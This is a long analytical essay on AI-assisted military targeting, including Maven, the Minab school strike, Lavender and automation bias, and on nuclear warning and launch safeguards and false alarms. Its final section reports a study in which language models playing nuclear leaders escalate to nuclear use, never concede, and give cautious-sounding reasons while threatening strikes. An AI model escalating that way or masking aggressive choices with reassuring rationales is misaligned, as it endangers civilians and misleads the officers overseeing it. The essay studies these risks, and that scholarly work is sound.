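Suppose analysts believe that a storehouse on an enemy naval base holds missiles. They can propose it as a deliberate target, which is one that planners choose in advance using intelligence and satellite images. The proposal must then pass several checks.

In target development, analysts record where the building is, how the enemy uses it and why destroying it would help. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a manual in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions". Other intelligence specialists then vet the target by checking whether the evidence supports the description. In validation, military lawyers and planners ask whether the attack would be lawful, follow the rules of engagement and serve the commander's aims. They also check the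 target against the no-strike list of places that the law normally protects, such as schools and hospitals.

Next, planners estimate the harm to civilians by working out how far the blast and fragments would reach and how many civilians are likely to be within that range. They may choose a smaller bomb or attack at night to lower the number. The more civilians a strike puts at risk, the more senior the commander who must approve it. American doctrine once included a numerical cut-off for expected civilian casualties, but the Pentagon removed it in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018*. Without that cut-off, the orders for each campaign have to define in some other way which strikes need a more senior commander's approval.

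The estimate can only be as accurate as the description of the building. If the storehouse has become a school and nobody has updated the file, planners will expect few civilians inside and their estimate will be too low. A commander more junior than the real danger requires may then approve the strike.

Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that reviewers look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gives them one more chance to notice a problem. If something seems odd, reviewers can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes.

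Extra checks add much protection for civilians only if they use different evidence. Suppose there are four checks and each catches 80 per cent of wrong targets. If the checks are independent, 0.2⁴ of the wrong targets get through, or 1.6 in every 1,000. If all four reviewers rely on the same database entry, the last three may catch nothing that the first one missed, and as many as 200 in every 1,000 could get through.

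### What Maven speeds up

The Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which agencies had only just begun to phase out, also summarise documents.

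| Step | What Maven or a language model can do | What people still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Combine data from many sensors, summarise documents and suggest targets | Whether the information is current |
| Vetting and validation | Gather the relevant material faster | Whether the evidence is good and the attack lawful |
| Planning the attack | Rank targets, find the best-placed unit, and propose weapons and routes | Whether another weapon or time would endanger fewer civilians |
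| Approval | Put the target in front of the commander | Whether to strike |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that this work used to take "eight or nine systems" and that people moved detections between them by hand, KTVZ reported. Maven lets staff do it in one program, and Albergotti writes that it cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

The time saved could make strikes safer or more dangerous, depending on how commanders use it. Suppose analysts prepare 100 targets a day, 5 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers have an hour for each. If an hour's review catches 80 per cent of the errors, one wrong target a day gets through. Now suppose software lets the analysts prepare 500 targets a day and halves their error rate, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each review then lasts 12 minutes. If it catches only 40 per cent of the errors,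 7.5 wrong targets a day get through. The share of wrong strikes has risen from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, even though the error rate before review has halved. If the commander had kept to 100 targets and used the spare analysts as reviewers, fewer wrong targets would have got through than before.

### The case for speed and precision

Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI gives the United States an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the headquarters for the war in Iran, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported. Some retired generals worry about falling behind. Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander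 of US Army Futures Command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement.

The argument for speed is strongest when a target can move. A rocket launcher, for example, may drive away within minutes of firing. According to Albergotti, AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets. Commanders can probably spend another day checking a fixed target, such as a decades-old naval base, without losing the chance to strike it.

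There is less public evidence for precision. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, which show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The technology is changing fast, so newer versions may do much better. The figures also measure a different skill from the one needed at Minab, where reviewers had to find out whether the use of a known building had changed.

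Several reports indicate that a Tomahawk, an accurate cruise missile, hit the school. Accuracy reduces the danger to buildings around the target, but it does not protect people inside a building that planners targeted by mistake.

### Thirteen thousand targets

By mid-April the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). That is an average of about 290 targets a day over the 45 days from 28 February to 13 April. AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, which are groups of aircraft and weapons for a mission.

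No public figure shows how many people checked these targets or how long they took. Cooper said that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If ten people had divided all the targets among themselves and each worked ten hours a day, they would have had about 21 minutes per target, while one person would have had about two. The team did not have to review every strike, so these figures are not estimates of actual review times. They do suggest how little such a team could contribute at that pace unless others had done most of the work beforehand.

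Analysts had built up the Iranian target list over decades, so the daily average understates the time people spent on many fixed sites. The weak point was keeping old files up to date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on The Washington Post, describes large amounts of intelligence for each target, some of it years old. In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists, which left reviewers with more to check as the deadline approached.

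Just Security lists inaccuracy, overreliance on AI and a faster tempo as separate risks to civilians, but in practice they make each other worse. A reviewer with two minutes has to rely on the software's summary, so an error in that summary matters more.

### The school in Minab

The target was a complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

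The Washington Post (2026) also found two later clues, an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017 and new walls in 2022 that separated a building now used as a medical clinic. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Hegseth alleged that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks, but experts told the Post that a school does not become a lawful target because it is beside or even inside a military compound.

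Analysts had therefore had about ten years to correct the file. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, a source told CNN, but its findings never reached the targeting database. Better detection alone would not have fixed the problem, because the new information also had to reach the people choosing targets. The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it used flawed intelligence to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, according to TRT World.

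The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

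A strike could go ahead without anyone acting on the alerts. A conservative default would have kept a target with an old file off the approved list until someone had looked at recent images. Commanders might object that analysts could not have updated every file in time, and that surprise matters most in the opening hours of a war. That objection is serious for targets that can move, such as ships in harbour or missiles on trucks, but much weaker for buildings.

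Under the first rule from the opening section, the check would have taken little effort compared with its expected benefit. Suppose one old file in 1,000 covers a building that is now a school, a check of new images catches 90 per cent of these cases, and hitting a school causes a loss of 10,000 on the scale used there. The expected benefit of each check is 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9. Checking new images of a fixed building might take 1 in staff time and 2 in delay on the same scale, a total of 3. The check is therefore worthwhile, even though about 999 in 1,000 would find nothing.

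The law of war similarly requires militaries to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence violated this requirement. A full legal judgement would need to establish who knew the file was old and what they had time to do. If CNN's sources are right that the software warned senior commanders, it will be hard to argue that another check was not feasible.

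### What is known of AI's part

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target or caused the mistake in the school's file. Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who gathered intelligence and studied satellite photographs. The site would have been a deliberate target from a list that long predates the current tools. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can.

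That is plausible for a system that compares new images with old ones or searches public listings. But a language model that only summarises the target file would have repeated the mistake, probably in clear and confident prose. The result depends on which information the software can use, and CNN's account suggests the relevant findings were in a different system.

AI may also have contributed indirectly. If Maven let planners prepare more targets for the first day, it could have increased the pressure to skip checks. It may also have given this target higher priority or suggested the weapon. None of this has been established, and Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting throughout the campaign.

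An earlier case suggests that the answer may never be known. In February 2024 American aircraft struck dozens of sites in Iraq and Syria, and officials acknowledged using AI in the campaign. Asked later about civilian deaths in Iraq, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. If that is true, the Pentagon cannot calculate how often AI contributes to a wrong strike. To do that, it would need a record of what the software suggested for each target and what the reviewers changed.

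### An inquiry without public findings

Analysts finished two stages of a battle damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always carries out a third stage after a notable strike, studying all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened, but by early July nobody had ordered it, Cohen's sources said. An American official disputed their account and told CNN that a separate inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

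The general submitted a first version of that inquiry in April. Central Command then held on to it because, the official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. More than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). Trump told Fox News that he doubted there could ever be "a conclusive report", though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible.

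A complicated inquiry can reasonably take months, but Central Command's decision to restrict access to the interviews is harder to justify. According to Cohen's sources, it let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had said, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Those commanders might have learned from them which warnings people were ignoring and which files were out of date.

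One source thought senior leaders were trying to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA analysis contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. This is an anonymous opinion about motive, but analysts who saw what happened to Kruse would have reason to be careful about volunteering bad news, whatever his superiors intended.

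### Do reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Commanders reportedly ignored a warning from their software before the Minab strike, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. They may have seen so many alerts about old files that the alerts no longer stood out. Automation bias is a greater danger when the software is wrong and gives no warning.

Psychologists have measured that danger in the laboratory. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it missed, while those without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid had come to assume that nothing was wrong unless it alerted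 them. Some also followed its bad advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew a lot. Task difficulty and participants' confidence also affected their choices.

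These experiments only partly reflect conditions in a targeting headquarters. The participants were not trained officers, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Officers may be more careful, but they work under more pressure and for longer hours. Still, the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found is a reason to worry that short training courses could teach sceptics just enough to make them trust the software.

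### Lavender

The best-known reports of hurried checks in war are about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. He also reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Some officers said they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

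The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but called the figures "baseless in fact". According to The Cove, the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records of individual checks, which the army has not published.

If the reported figures are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days, and the list would have contained about 3,700 errors. The Cove gives a hypothetical case in which the list was a tenth as long and the error rate was 1 per cent, which would mean 37 errors. Even then, the army would need a check that could find those 37. Confirming that a target is a man would find few of them, because a wrongly listed man would pass.

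In a 2025 article that The Cove quotes, Peter Layton says he thinks software like this affects more than the final decision. It favours whatever is easy to measure and encourages people to act on the easier target. An officer may therefore approve a correct suggestion without asking whether the strike is worth making.

The Cove describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The Cove proposes several checks for Australian units. One is to read out the model's name, its confidence score and where its data came from before the commander decides. Another requires a second person to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The most useful may be for the legal officer to ask whether the evidence shows the target to be lawful "independent of the AI".

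That question makes the reviewer look for different evidence, which should catch more errors than reading the same summary twice. The Cove's proposed flag for suspect data is weaker because it would change the paperwork and trigger a review after the attack, but it "does not stop the strike". The alerts in the Pentagon's targeting platform had the same limitation.

### Fewer people to look for civilian harm

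As the pace of strikes rose, the Pentagon cut the staff responsible for preventing and investigating civilian deaths. Central Command lost nine of its ten specialists, and The Intercept (2026) reports cuts at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the whole military. During the same period, the armed forces put more effort into using AI for targeting and for reducing civilian harm.

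The Pentagon said it was carrying out a "strategic reassessment" and had moved these functions into the regional commands, according to AllMind AI's *Pentagon concedes it's reworking how it wants to handle efforts to minimize*. A reasonable argument for the move is that specialists who work beside the planners can influence a strike before it happens. But the team at Central Command, one of those regional commands, is down to one person.

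Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way to receive reports of civilian deaths after the attack on Venezuela in January. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to submit some, the Pentagon referred the group to the Center of Excellence, which had lost staff. Such reports are among the few ways to learn that a strike hit the wrong target after commanders have recorded it as a success. If nobody collects them, the measured error rate will fall whether or not the real rate does.

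### New doctrine

Soon afterwards, in April 2026, the Pentagon approved changes to its joint doctrine on targeting. Bloomberg reported the changes in June. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), the new text refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from systems with a human in the loop. The newer systems would instead have a human on the loop.

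Wondrasek takes the change to mean that people can no longer assume a human always pulls the trigger. That goes beyond the quoted words, which do not specify the action. An AI initiates an action whether it turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck or launches a missile. Doctrine is also guidance for commanders and does not replace the directive on autonomous weapons. However, a general move towards monitoring is hard to reconcile with Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision, unless the Pentagon specifies which actions AI may start.

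The revision covered more than AI. The U.S. Air Force (2026) updated its own targeting doctrine to match the joint text, with 50 revised definitions, and added requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm. The doctrine now gives Air Force planners more duties towards civilians, but the specialists who could help with them have become scarce.

### The September hearing

In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. On 16 September, the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on the subject. James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, hosted it, and the five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

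Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions, because the software leaves people less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics' concerns went beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. One of the witnesses worked for Human Rights Watch, which had raised a related concern at the United Nations in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces using AI to help decide whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

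American policy covers this kind of software poorly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover standalone systems that recommend targets, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute the lack of attention to a "flawed presumption" that such systems leave human judgement intact. The presumption fails if the person approving a strike has two minutes and no other source of information, even though the decision is formally theirs.

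The commission can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the House floor. The Senate's defence bill has more force, and its rules emphasise human judgement and responsibility. But the senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association. A rule requiring human judgement would do little to protect a school like the one in Minab unless it also made someone check recent images before approving a target from a ten-year-old file.

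## Nuclear warning and launch

Nobody can reverse a nuclear strike, so governments have put more checks on nuclear weapons than on any others. Most of these checks date from the Cold War, when American and Soviet crews had minutes to decide whether a computer's warning of attack was real. Several of the warnings were false, and declassified papers show in some detail how people dealt with them.

### Always and never

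American nuclear weapon designers work to two demands, known as "always" and "never". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. The demands conflict because any lock that prevents an unauthorised launch could also stop an authorised one in a real war, by jamming or by needing a code that does not arrive.

The directive on autonomous weapons sets no acceptable failure rate, but the rules on accidental nuclear explosions do. Since 1968 the Pentagon has required the chance of such an explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Trials could not prove that a weapon meets these limits, because testers would have to burn about three million weapons without a nuclear explosion to be 95 per cent confident of the second figure. Engineers rely on the design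 instead. In many American weapons, a "strong link" keeps electric current from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, and a "weak link" fails early in a fire, so that the weapon defaults to being unable to detonate.

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers check a launch order against sealed codes and then turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same, so a rogue officer would need three accomplices.

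Coded locks, called permissive action links, protect nuclear weapons from people who get past the guards. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe. Without the code, a crew can't arm the weapon, and too many wrong guesses disable it. For decades, the US Navy did without these locks on its submarine missiles because a submarine that lost contact with shore might never receive the code.

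None of these gates applies to the president, who alone may order an American nuclear strike and needs nobody's agreement. The codes are used to confirm that an order is genuine, but confirming that the attack it responds to is real depends on the warning system.

Governments also had to decide what happens if nobody is left to give an order. An American missile crew that receives no valid order does not launch. But if every crew held fire, an enemy could escape retaliation by killing the leaders first, much as it could protect a rocket launcher from the drone in the opening example by jamming the radio. British prime ministers therefore write sealed letters, kept on submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders after the leadership was dead. In most accounts, a crew in a bunker still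 had to take the final step, and could do so only if commanders had activated the system, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had been lost.

### Who joins the call

The American warning system of the Cold War escalated alerts through a chain of conference calls. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms in June 1980. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because satellites and radars detect different things, each is a check on the other.

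Four command posts shared the results: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles from Nebraska; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles fired from Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner and destroy some of the radars and command posts.

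| Conference | Who joins | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Decide whether the data could mean a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Work out what the threat is and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Deal with a threat that persists | None, then or earlier |

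At the end of a missile display conference, NORAD's commander judged whether the data as a whole pointed to a threat. If a threat was possible, the alarm went to a higher level. Officers held these conferences every three or four days on average, so most false alarms had to be resolved at this stage to leave senior leaders time for other work. Engineers could have reduced the number of false alarms by making the satellites less sensitive, but the satellites might then have missed a real launch.

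Two of the four alarms that reached the second level came from real objects. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object falling from space for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* covers this incident. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine-launched missiles for training, and one seemed to be on an unusual course. The other two alarms came from within NORAD's computer system.

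### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass attack on North America. Ten interceptors took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile bases went on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. After six minutes the satellites had still not confirmed an attack, and officials concluded that there was none.

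The attack shown on the screens was a simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the best-known account, in which a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes test data getting into the live system, which sounds more like a software trial that nobody had properly separated from operations. A NORAD board investigated for four months, much as it would a plane crash, with a final test in February 1980 (NORAD, 1980).

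The solution worked for either version. NORAD built a separate site for developing and testing software, so a simulated attack could no longer reach the live displays from the test site. Approval to buy the equipment would normally have taken 12 to 18 months, but senior officials got it through in under two months. The quick approval made the system safer, and Hart and Goldwater wanted to exempt warning computers altogether from the ordinary purchasing rules, which also covered payroll computers. A typical upgrade to the warning system took five to seven years.

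Relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough in November 1979 for the officers on duty to doubt the attack warning from the start, and they could check with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The pattern on the screen did not help them tell whether the warning was false, because someone had designed it to look like a real attack.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. A little later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

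Within minutes all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

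The escalation chain itself caused some confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat, but a conference at that level triggered automatic precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The presidential command aircraft near Washington also taxied into position during the June alarms, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

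In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the device behind the 3 June false alarm had also produced a six-second false alarm on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers changed the software to recognise the error. On 6 June, the fault returned while they were trying to reproduce it, and the new software did not identify it immediately. Bomber crews started their engines a second time.

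NORAD later stopped using the warning format for its line tests, added error checks and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any sign of a missile attack. It changed this default so that he would usually first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

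Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. Time quoted Brown as telling Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer data. The system's best feature is that it distinguishes between actions people can undo and those they can't. Crews can start engines on little evidence because they can switch them off again, but a launch needs far more. But the senators also asked whether command posts still confused by bad data could have dealt with a real attack that came afterwards. And in a crisis, Soviet observers might have mistaken the starting of bomber engines for preparations to attack.

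### Petrov's report

The best-known false alarm was on the Soviet side. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket flames.

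Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but that he had been far from certain.

The evidence does not show that Petrov saved the world, as some accounts claim. He could not launch anything, since his job was to report to people who would advise the leadership. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had called the attack real, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. Most of the details come from Petrov and a few former colleagues, who spoke publicly only in the 1990s. Still, less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were dangerously bad. A report confirming the computer's warning would have reached leaders more ready than usual to believe it.

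### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's suspicion of his computer has a mathematical justification. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. It has just given an alarm.

Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore 990 ÷ 1,000,990, or about 0.1 per cent, even though the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks.

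If a second sensor were just as good and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, both would detect 980 of the attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only about 1,000 times. If both give an alarm, the chance of an attack is 980 ÷ 1,980, or about 49 per cent. With a third such sensor, the chance would rise to 99.9 per cent if all three gave an alarm.

The gain depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty computer handles the data from both sensors, it can cause false alarms on both at once.

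| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance of attack when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

Even a rare fault shared by two warning sources removes most of the benefit of having both, because two unrelated false alarms on the same day are much rarer. In June 1980 the command posts had several displays, but NORAD's messages to all of them went through the same device. The data that helped came directly from the sensors.

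The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. In a crisis, officers might put that likelihood at one in a thousand per day, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 50 per cent. This makes a false alarm much more believable, even though the sensor is no more accurate. Officers who overestimate the danger beforehand will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

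### Promises about human control

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement is not a treaty, does not define control and provides no way to check whether either side is complying. Inspectors would find compliance hard to check anyway, because a government could change a command post's software without visibly changing the building.

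American law is slightly more specific. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act also mentions checking that orders are genuine. However, the provision is a statement of policy, with no penalty or inspector to enforce it.

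The Biden administration's policy was broader than the one in the 2025 act. It required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, which could cover warning as well as launch. The 2024 framework on AI in national security made removing that human one of its nine banned uses, and Trump revoked the framework in June 2026. The policy in the 2025 act survived, but its wording focuses on carrying out the decision.

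The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would turn part of this policy into a firm ban. It would bar the military from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

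The two chambers had to negotiate the final wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, comes with a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between them. The ban was not yet law on that date, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped the committee's wording.

### What a launch ban leaves out

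The Pentagon would find a ban on AI in launch decisions fairly easy to accept, since no American official is publicly asking to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. The harder choices concern the work that comes before the president decides. AI could sort the satellites' heat signals, combine them with radar tracks, summarise an alarm for senior leaders or rank the possible responses, but the committee's clause doesn't mention any of these uses.

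There is a good argument for using AI in warning. If it cut each sensor's false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the errors stayed independent, an alarm from both sensors would mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack instead of 49. Officers would also face fewer false alarms, which should make it easier to take the remaining alarms seriously. In 1979 a senior State Department adviser complained of "complacency" about false alarms.

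But suppose the same model processes the data from both sensors, and a tenth of its remaining false alarms affect both at once. The chance that an attack is under way when both give an alarm falls to about 9 per cent, much lower than with the older sensors, even though each sensor now gives a tenth as many false alarms. Testing each sensor separately would show only the improvement. Governments that use AI in warning therefore need to process each sensor's data with a different model, trained on different data, and let officers see the readings before any model has processed them.

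Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack on the United States, so engineers must train a warning model on missile tests and simulated attacks. Its accuracy in a real attack would remain unknown, and it might be most confident about events that resemble a simulation, such as the false alarm of November 1979.

A language model could also remove one of the clues that helped officers in June 1980, when the numbers on their displays jumped about in a way they wouldn't in a real attack. A model asked to summarise those displays might produce a clear paragraph about a growing submarine attack. The president would still make the decision, as the law requires, but with evidence that looked more reliable than it was.

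In planning, a model's influence is less visible. If a president has ten minutes and a model offers three responses, the president will probably choose one of the three. If the model left out the option of waiting for more evidence, it could have a large effect on the result without making the decision itself. Automation bias would make that worse, especially since no president has experience of a real nuclear attack to compare the advice with.

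### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

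On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers ranking them. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew it was an accident.

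| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is two cases and the 7 per cent for Gemini is one. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game raised each to full nuclear war. But in three footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose full war. If the main text is right, only Gemini chose it deliberately.

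GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of each scenario's story. But real warning systems also work under deadlines, so a model that seems restrained in untimed tests may need to be tested again with a time limit.

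None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made an opponent back down.

The models' explanations are worrying in a different way, because they would sound reasonable in a briefing. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, then predicted that no strike would come. An officer who read only these warnings might think the model had taken the danger into account.

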